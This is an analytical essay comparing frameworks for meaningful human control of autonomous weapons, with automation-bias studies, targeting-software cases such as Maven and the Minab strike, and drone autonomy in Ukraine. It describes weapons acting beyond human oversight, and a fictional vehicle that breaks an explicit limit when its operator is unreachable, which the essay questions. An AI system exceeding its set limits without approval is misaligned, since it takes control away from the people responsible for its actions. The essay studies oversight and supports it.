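| 5 | "program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Unacceptable | The weapon both selects the target and attacks it |

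Noel Sharkey argues that requiring a person to approve each target is not enough to put a weapon under human control, a stricter standard than many people would apply. He cites an experiment in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He accepts a person choosing targets from a list, provided that they have time to consider the options.

The grading seems to rely too heavily on whether the machine offers a list of targets or a single recommendation. The levels describe what the person does but don't measure how well the person can do it. An officer with an hour and all the original images may think harder about one recommended target than an officer who must pick from forty in a minute.

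Noel Sharkey's five conditions for real control fill much of this gap. A commander or operator should:

1. know the full context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely;
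5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Ekelhof's pilot fails at least the first two conditions. The commanders who approved the strike on Minab chose from targets that software had helped to rank, which the second level permits, but they did not know what was at the site. The conditions are therefore a better guide to policy than the levels, although some need interpretation. The last condition, for example, must apply to the attack as a whole. Otherwise it would rule out artillery, because a gun crew can stop firing but cannot recall a shell in mid-air.

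Neither the levels nor the conditions distinguish between targets. Under them, having only a few seconds to veto an attack is unacceptable whether the target is an incoming missile or a person. Noel Sharkey has some grounds for refusing to exempt defensive weapons. Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people, and he attributes such errors to the need to veto quickly. But a navy that followed his advice could not let a Phalanx fire on its own at an approaching missile.

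### Rules that depend on the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the five levels, slightly modified, but make the level a weapon needs depend on the circumstances. They think every attempt at a single formula has been either too loose or too strict. They cite the Dutch government's "wider loop" as too loose because it counts control as sufficient if commanders exercised it while planning the attack, even if the weapon then acts without restraint. A formula is too strict if it requires the same control over a gun that intercepts rockets as over a weapon that searches for targets in a town.

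Their alternative is a set of "if-then" rules. The first half of each rule describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The second half states the control that people must have. By default, a person has to choose the target, with or without a list of suggestions from a program. States could then agree on exceptions:

- If planners already know that a military target exists and where it is, a person need only approve the attack, because people chose the target earlier.
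- If the weapon finds targets during the mission, approval is enough only in a predictable environment where a person confirms that no civilians are present.
- If the weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, a person may supervise and override it. The Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS gun system could qualify.
- If the weapon loiters, relies on learned behaviour or operates in a swarm, its behaviour is harder to predict, and this counts strongly in favour of having a person choose the target.

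They allow no exception for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation.

A rule might therefore say that if a ship's gun fires only at missiles approaching a crewed vessel on the open sea, a member of the crew must supervise the gun and be able to override it. Noel Sharkey would reject this arrangement. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe their fourth level more generously than he does, as supervision with a power to override rather than "restricted time to veto", but the crew has the same few seconds under either description. They disagree with Sharkey over whether the type of target and the location can make up for a weak veto. For a missile at sea they probably can, since a wrong shot into empty sky does little damage, though mistaken Patriot launches have killed aircrew.

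Conditional rules are hard to apply when their conditions conflict. An army might send a weapon to a known bunker and have it circle for an hour before striking. The bunker is a planned target, so human approval would be enough, but the circling is a reason to require more human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini call loitering a "compelling factor" but don't say how long a weapon must loiter before this factor outweighs the exception for planned targets.

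The exceptions also depend on international agreement. Without it, the default would forbid the automatic mode of ship guns that navies have used for decades. A government could write the exceptions into its own rules in the meantime, but that would remove the main safeguard, which is that no state can exempt its own weapons.

### Measuring control without a ladder

Boulanin and colleagues divide the problem into who exercises control, over what, when and how, rather than grading it by level. Everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack exercises control. They need control over the weapon's use in a specific attack and over the consequences. The need for control at the time of the attack determines what designers, testers and trainers must do beforehand.

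Boulanin and colleagues answer the "how" by combining their three kinds of measure: limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings and human supervision. The limits on the weapon can cover its targets, its range, how long it may operate and how much damage it may do. They can also include a list of places it must never strike, or a mechanism that shuts it down if something fails.

One kind of control can partly make up for a shortfall in another. If nobody can supervise a weapon, its user can give it a narrower target profile and a shorter flight. Boulanin and colleagues do not think that supervision is enough by itself, and they cite research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke on how many people it takes to run robots safely. Their formula adds the number of vehicles to the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such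 drones would need 21, which casts doubt on the hope that a single operator could supervise a whole swarm.

The scheme appeals to defence ministries because they can write many of these limits as numbers, such as 20 minutes or four square kilometres, and test whether a weapon keeps to them. But it does not specify how much shorter a weapon's flight should be if no one supervises it, so two governments could apply the scheme in good faith to the same weapon and disagree.

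Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. From these they derive four requirements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings; human action while that information is still valid, with a chance to intervene; and people who are accountable for the result.

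They divide these requirements into three stages. Before a war, designers, buyers and trainers have to produce a weapon whose behaviour its users can predict. During an attack, the commander weighs what the weapon should achieve in that place against what might go wrong. Afterwards, somebody has to establish who was responsible. Each stage depends on the others, because a commander cannot predict what an untested weapon will do, and designers have less reason to be careful if nobody will hold them to account.

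Roff and Moyes assess human control attack by attack. The law puts the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", so Roff and Moyes conclude that people must apply their judgment to each attack, close to the fighting. A general's orders for a campaign are not enough, they argue, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. Otherwise an army could release weapons over a province for a week, call the whole operation one attack and claim that a person had approved it. The weakness of this standard, which Roff and Moyes admit, is that nobody has defined how large an attack can be or how long it can last. They also accept that one attack can involve several targets.

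Umbrello thinks such proposals focus too much on the last person in the chain. On this view, Ekelhof's pilot controls little, but the armed forces as an organisation may control the operation well, because their planners, lawyers and analysts have already set its limits. Even a fully autonomous weapon would then operate within a plan that people made. Boulanin and colleagues reply that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

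The Minab strike supports their reply. Many people shared control over it, and one of them had noticed the change to the school years before, but the commanders who ordered the strike were relying on old information. Sharing control across an organisation works only if the person who decides learns what the others know.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think that "control" is the wrong aim for machines that act on their own. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out that officers do not closely control their human subordinates either. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which the commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines similarly, with a person keeping command by setting the intent and limits,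 and the machine making its own decisions within them.

They object to constant oversight because it requires a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and because it slows down systems whose main advantage is speed. It seems paradoxical to them to buy autonomous machines and then stop them from acting autonomously.

In a fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks a route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and orders it to report, with a recommendation, any detour that would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this but is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

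Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good initiative, which a commander would expect from a human subordinate. But the machine also exceeded an explicit limit when nobody could object. The stakes in this example are low, since keeping a casualty hidden justifies a slightly longer drive. If an armed vehicle left its permitted search area for equally sensible reasons, it could kill people before a human had the chance to approve or reject its decision.

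Mission command also relies on mutual trust, a basic principle that Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge does not carry over to machines. They argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to deployment. Tracing that chain identifies people to hold responsible, but it does not show that they could have foreseen what the machine would do.

The approach is safer if the machine cannot waive its own limits. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, had something closer to this in mind. She modelled it on the advance directive, in which patients state what doctors may do if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would specify in advance what the machine may do in various situations. The diplomats in Geneva have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which keeps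 the word "control" that Hepworth and colleagues want to replace.

### Turning control into a number

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most precise method. It was designed for cyber weapons (programs that attack computer systems), but the five factors it measures also apply to physical weapons. An assessor scores each factor from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by the factor's weight and adds up the results.

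| Dimension | Weight | What earns 0 | What earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody documented the weapon's behaviour before deployment | Its behaviour is known across all intended conditions |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The user cannot tell how it will select targets | The user can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | An operator can abort at any time |
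| Time | 0.10 | An action becomes visible only when it is irreversible | The user has hours or more to respond |
| Audit | 0.10 | No record of its actions survives | People outside the unit can review a full record |

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept hidden access to American infrastructure for years, scored highest of the eleven real operations examined. It received 0.70 for understanding, 0.65 for prediction, 0.61 for override and 0.70 for both time and audit, for an overall score of 0.66.

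The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *w* is the weight of override, and *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian. *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The formula gives the pass mark, which is the total score of an imaginary system that only just complies with the law. That system scores 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93, for override and *p* for everything else. If *p* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, and all eleven operations fall well below it. If the target is certainly civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98.

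These decimals suggest more certainty than exists. No court has adopted a ratio of 15, and the law of proportionality contains no such number. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and found no published survey of experts from which to derive them. They also had three separate copies of a language model score the same cases. The copies agreed closely with one another and, like Nayak and colleagues, gave all eleven operations failing scores. But they gave an invented, well-governed defensive system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875, whereas the researchers had given it a passing 0.91. The method is therefore more convincing at identifying very poor control than at certifying good control.

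### One munition under every scheme

Suppose an operator watching video from a loitering munition sees what looks like an enemy supply truck on a country road and selects it. The munition begins its dive. Thirty seconds before impact, jamming cuts the radio link, but the munition follows the truck by itself and destroys it. Tan reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, although operators flew them most of the way.

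An assessor using the numerical method might give the munition 0.8 for understanding, because the army has tested it well, and 1 for prediction, because it has one target. Override gets 0.5, the prescribed score when aborting depends on a channel that may fail. Time gets 0, since the operator sees nothing after the link breaks, and audit gets 0.5 because the records stop at the same moment.

(0.25 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.30 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 0) + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.65

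If the assessor estimates a one-in-five chance that the truck is civilian, the pass mark is (0.70 × 0.2) + (0.30 × 0.93), or 0.42, and the munition passes easily.

Suppose another assessor believes control is mostly the ability to stop an attack, and so gives override a weight of 0.60, understanding and prediction 0.15 each, and time and audit 0.05 each. The same munition scores just under 0.60, while the pass mark rises to 0.64, so it fails. Nayak and colleagues tested a smaller shift, raising the weight of override only to 0.45, at which the munition would still pass.

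The full method also requires each separate score to match that of the imaginary system, whatever the weights. The munition scores 0.5 for override, far below the imaginary system's 0.93, so it fails even with the original weights. If a government adopted only the total, a good score for prediction would hide the lack of any way to stop the weapon.

The other schemes diverge as well, particularly if the munition loses sight of the truck and attacks a similar one nearby.

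| Scheme | It hits the selected truck | It switches to a similar truck |
|---|---|---|
| Loop terms | In the loop until the link fails, out of the loop afterwards | Out of the loop |
| American definitions | Semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target | Autonomous, because the weapon selected the target |
| Noel Sharkey | Level 1 when the operator chooses, but nobody can then notice changes or abort | Level 5, unacceptable |
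| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Allowed, because a person chose the target | Forbidden |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Depends on the time, the area and whether civilians are near | Hard to justify unless the area contains only military trucks |
| Roff and Moyes | One attack, acceptable if the information is still valid and something can intervene | Forbidden if it counts as a new attack |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Allowed within the commander's intent | Possibly allowed, if the intent covers other trucks |
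| Nayak and colleagues | The total can pass, but override fails | Prediction falls, and override still fails |

For the selected truck, the proposals differ on how long control has to last. The American definitions and Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules depend mainly on who chose the target, while Noel Sharkey's conditions apply until the attack is over. The difference matters if a family walks up to the truck during the last thirty seconds, because the operator's choice was sound when made but nobody can correct it. Roff and Moyes accept that "another system, process, or human" may make the timely intervention. A munition that turned away automatically when people approached could therefore meet their standard, provided it recognised people reliably.

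The schemes divide differently over the second truck. An older version of the US Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not engage new targets after losing communications. Most of the other schemes lead to the same result. Mission command is the exception, because a subordinate who loses one target and finds another that serves the same purpose has arguably shown initiative.

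A government can avoid much of this argument by regulating what the munition does when the link fails. It could require the munition to abort, let it continue towards the selected target or let it search for a new one. Requiring it to abort gives the most control, but any enemy with a good jammer could then defeat the munition. A middle course would let the munition pursue the selected truck for a fixed number of seconds, in an area where the operator saw no civilians just before the link failed. It would have to abort if it lost sight of the truck. Noel Sharkey's conditions, read strictly, would still rule this out.

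## Checking that the human really decides

Requiring a person to approve each target achieves little if that person could not realistically refuse. An officer with full authority to reject targets may still approve almost all of them because the program is usually right, many more targets are waiting, and nothing on the screen gives reason for doubt. In the records, such an approval looks the same as one made after an hour of thought.

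### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, such as accepting the label "rocket launcher" for a truck carrying pipes. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. More accurate software can make these mistakes more likely, because checking seems pointless when it rarely turns up a problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

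People also reject good advice from computers, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Teaching officers to distrust computers could therefore stop them from following bad advice but lead them to reject good advice.

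Displays affect how well people can judge the advice. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the operators of a remote weapon perceive it and its surroundings only through the interface, so they cannot take into account anything the interface omits. Designers can add explanations of how the software reached its conclusion, but Puscas warns that these make the display more complex and can weaken control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

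### What the experiments found

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, so the controller would need a computer's help to find one for a new target. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the computer should also recommend a missile. Nobody did this job yet, so they tested 64 engineering undergraduates using paper printouts.

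After about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz, each student completed two trials. A printed table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to redirect each one, and the student circled the best choice. In one trial, the table also had symbols that ranked the missiles. For half of the students this ranking was wrong, because the algorithm could not use a piece of intelligence that they had.

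Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), whether or not it was correct. The ranking made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but they made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain suspect automation bias but do not claim to have proved it. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to consider, which made their problem harder. All the students were choosing a missile, a much narrower task than judging whether a target is lawful.

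The result still influenced the design. In the next prototype, the computer listed the missiles that could reach the target but did not recommend one. Cummings and Guerlain also cite a 2001 experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when the aid's advice was accurate, and worse when the advice was wrong. The researchers who ran the experiment recommended that imperfect systems show people the situation instead of telling them what to do.

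Later studies were much larger. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

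How often participants switched after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds.

However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it also counts people who took good advice. The respondents had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting a suggestion.

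Kahn and colleagues partly addressed this problem in May 2025 by running the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the 2022 survey who had also attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

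Those figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was correct. The estimated rates of following wrong advice were 8.3 per cent for cadets, even though they had a picture in front of them, and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Encouragingly, the cadets did better, and Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely reason, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference. They took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. Their trust was also more selective, as they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

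Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably much too high. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had no reason to switch.

Real reviewers probably do worse than the cadets. Everyone in the two aircraft studies had to give an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software often sees the recommendation first. Nobody in the studies had already reviewed hundreds of targets that shift, as an officer might have. The cadet study also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so it cannot show how often officers overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

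### Patriot crews in 2003

Accounts differ on the year in which Patriot missiles hit a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. Horowitz and Kahn date both accidents to 2003, the year of the invasion. One of their sources is a British defence ministry document from 2004, which may explain some of the confusion.

The initial failures were in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft. The crews could have held fire, but Horowitz and Kahn describe an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The organisation had therefore made much of the human decision earlier, when it taught its crews to rely on the system. A crew that believes a missile is seconds away is poorly placed to question that training.

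### Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports alleged that people reviewing Lavender's suggestions had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. Their brief judgment relies on a single newspaper investigation, published by the Washington Post in December 2024, and does not settle how carefully reviewers examined each name.

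The two explanations describe different failures. If reviewers had only a few seconds, they approved strikes without really considering them. If commanders chose a low threshold, people did decide to accept more mistakes. If a program correctly estimates each man's chance of being a fighter, a list of 1,000 men rated at 95 per cent will include about 50 who are not fighters. A list of 1,000 rated at 80 per cent will include about 200. More time for each name would help only if the reviewers had evidence that the program lacked.

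So if the later account is right, an inspector who checked only the reviewers would miss the most important decision. The inspector would also have to ask who set the threshold and how many errors they expected.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Targeting takes far fewer people with Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the people it replaced presumably did routine work, but any of them might have noticed a mistake.

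According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks is weak evidence of how much control the person has, because it does not show how long they think between clicks or what lawyers and analysts have checked outside the program. Requiring more clicks would not necessarily make the decision more careful.

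Evidence on Maven's accuracy is limited. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent, with Maven's rate falling below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for such software and cover only object recognition, which is one part of choosing a target. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that Maven caused the increase, since an army may also have carried out more strikes or fought in more crowded places.

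The best-established fact about the Minab strike is the error in the data. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry blamed outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and The Washington Post (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. The correct information was easy to obtain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, says a 2018 satellite image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

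Human review exists partly to catch bad data, so its failure is a separate matter. Intelligence officers are expected to consult newer imagery when a target's file is old, but Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, reports that they apparently did not do so adequately. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab, although a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

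The claim that officials knew the data might be wrong remains an allegation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays it from CNN's three sources, who said the warnings were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets. Erfan relays a different claim, that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence and that it did not. Both could be true if the warnings came from another program or concerned the age of the files in general. But relying on a program that gives no warning is an error of omission, which calls for different training and software from a choice to ignore a warning.

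Maven's role is the most disputed. According to Erfan, officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, but Just Security notes that during the preliminary inquiry officials considered an error by an AI-assisted system unlikely. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats human error as the key factor and says that the Claude-powered part of Maven was not necessarily involved. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom Small Wars Journal quotes, blames both the people who did not update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

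After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. These functions could have caught the error at Minab, but they will also give reviewers more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose two reviewers each work 12 hours without a break on a list of 1,000 proposed targets. If they divide the list, they have about 86 seconds per target. If both must examine every target, each has about 43 seconds per target.

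Now suppose that 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong and that the reviewers catch one error in five. They reject 20 of the 100 wrong proposals and approve the other 80:

wrong attacks = proposals × share that are wrong × share of errors missed

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80

The number of reviewers and the error rate for Iran are not public, so these are not estimates for Iran. But the formula shows which changes help.

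| Proposals | Share wrong | Errors caught | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | None | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | One in five | 80 |
| 1,000 | 10% | One in two | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5% | One in five | 40 |
| 2,000 | 5% | One in ten | 90 |

The last row should worry a defence ministry most. The software has become twice as accurate, so the army uses it for twice as many targets. Its reviewers have half as much time for each one and have learned to expect good advice, so they catch fewer errors. The army now makes more wrong attacks than before the software improved, although a smaller proportion of its attacks are wrong.

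More reviewers would help, but if a careful check takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take about 333 hours of work, or 28 people on 12-hour shifts. A government that cannot provide that many reviewers can still approve fewer targets per day.

Extra time and extra reviewers help much less if everyone relies on the same information. A second reviewer who catches one in five of the remaining errors would reduce the 80 wrong attacks to 64. But if both reviewers look at the same outdated file, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed. Albergotti makes this point about Minab, where reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. With more time to study the same file, they might still have approved the attack.

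### Who answers for a wrong attack

The person who approved an attack is easy to identify afterwards, but may have had very little power to prevent the mistake. A reviewer who had 86 seconds to decide did not set that pace, buy the software or neglect the database. Punishing that reviewer may satisfy the public, but it will not give the next one more time.

Everyone else can point to somebody further along the chain. Erfan reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence ...". The analyst who noticed the school can say that the warning was on file, and commanders can say that reviewers had validated the target. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may be accurate, but it can also be used to say that nobody in particular was at fault.

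Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes a death for which no one can fairly be blamed. An autonomous weapon could create such a gap if its designers tested it thoroughly, its user deployed it carefully and it still mistook a farmer for a soldier. Minab seems different. If commanders dismissed warnings to save time, some of them are responsible in the ordinary sense, and the problem is that the government has not named them.

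A reasonable approach is to hold people responsible for what they had the power to change:

- Commanders who decide how many targets to attack each day should answer for the time that reviewers get.
- Senior officials should answer for staffing. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such official reviewed the Minab site.
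- Those who write the procedures should answer for how far staff must trust the software. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation can order its people to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault is not the operator's bias.
- Developers should answer for the display and for what they told buyers about the system's limits. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that the ethical problems of such systems often go unrecognised. The ethicist Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions matter more as a system becomes more autonomous.

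None of this excuses a reviewer who had time, saw contrary evidence and approved the target anyway. But it does mean that anyone calling for "ultimate human responsibility", the phrase behind a US Senate proposal of June 2026, needs to specify which humans are responsible for which decisions.

### Signs an inspector can look for

An inspector can examine the conditions under which an officer decides and test the results, but cannot observe whether the officer is thinking. No single sign is enough to show that the officer really decides.

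- Time per decision. The inspector should ask for the time spent on each target, especially during the busiest hours, because an average can hide a night on which reviewers approved hundreds of targets in a few seconds each. A useful comparison is how long the same staff take to check a target properly when nobody is hurrying them. Plenty of time does not prove that they used it.
- Rate of rejection. In the example above, the reviewers reject only 20 of 1,000 proposals. A rate of 2 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking, so the inspector should slip some proposals with known errors into a training exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security tests its staff in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. The exercise should include some unusual but correct targets too, or reviewers could pass by rejecting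 everything.
- Access to independent evidence. Reviewers need at least one source that the program did not use, such as a recent satellite image, and the date of every source should be visible. The inspector should check how often they actually open it. It is a good sign if they have to record their own view of a site before they see the recommendation.
- Power to stop an attack. The inspector should find out who can stop one, by what means and until what moment, and then watch them do it in an exercise. It also matters what happened to the last person who refused a target. If officers who reject many targets lose their posts, the others will learn to approve them.
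- Records. A name and a time show only that somebody clicked. A useful record also preserves what was on the screen, which version of the software was running, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and why. People outside the unit should be able to read it, since an officer who dismissed a warning has little reason to report it.

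## Weighing the military reasons for and against delegation

An officer who studies each target needs time to think and a working link to the weapon, and an enemy will try to take away both. Human control therefore has a military disadvantage. How large it is depends on the fighting, and most of the current evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### What pushes armies to delegate

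Jamming is the most immediate reason to delegate. A pilot steers an attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the drone stops receiving commands and often misses. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after losing the pilot's signal, and Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it has largely solved this problem for Ukraine. Ukraine began using it on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and extended it in 2026 to larger drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

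Militaries can counter jamming with fibre-optic cables as well as with software. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard now trail a fibre-optic cable, up from about a fifth. A cable carries no radio signal to jam, and the pilot stays in control until impact. But cables can snag, and no drone can carry enough cable to fly 200 kilometres. Jamming is therefore a much stronger reason to delegate at long range than at short range.

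Some attacks are also too fast for people to handle. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers its last 10 kilometres in 72 seconds. If twenty arrive together and a crew takes ten seconds to assess each one, assessing them all takes more than three minutes. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine shoots down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones. Zoria also relays President Zelenskyy's claim, based on Russian internal documents, that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

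The shortage of pilots is another reason to delegate. Axe puts Ukraine's production of short-range attack drones in the millions per year, and each normally needs a trained person for its whole flight. The Unmanned Systems Forces already account for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets with only 2.5 per cent of the army's personnel, according to *Сили безпілотних систем* by Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. A Ukrainian system called Pasika lets one operator manage dozens of drones, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. If 30 of them reach their targets within the same five minutes, the operator has ten seconds for each, so approval easily becomes a formality.

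Finally, governments want to keep their own soldiers alive, which is a serious moral reason for delegation as well as a military one. An aide's account in razomua.media suggests that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until this summer, wanted to remove people from the "kill zone" along the front and let robots fight there. But remote control already provides much of the protection. Autonomy adds protection mainly for the remote pilots, who often work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them.

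### How much of an attack drones complete alone

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact, but could not distinguish targets by themselves. At least one drone in the war can now do so. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, describes the Hornet, an American-made weapon that can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. A defence source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting.

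This does not show that the Hornets chose their own targets. Ukrainian soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) insist that people still make the decision to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently both armies used machine vision at scale only after an operator had picked the target. In most AI-assisted attacks, a person probably still makes the initial choice, and the weapon then completes the attack without human help.

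Both sides are now testing weapons that choose their own targets. Fedorov said that Ukraine had tried one in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. Newser's digest reports that some developers acknowledge their systems can already attack soldiers without human input.

In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, in a group of about six. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and sent no radio signals. The route was programmed in advance, and the software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the exact target on arrival. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled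 drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

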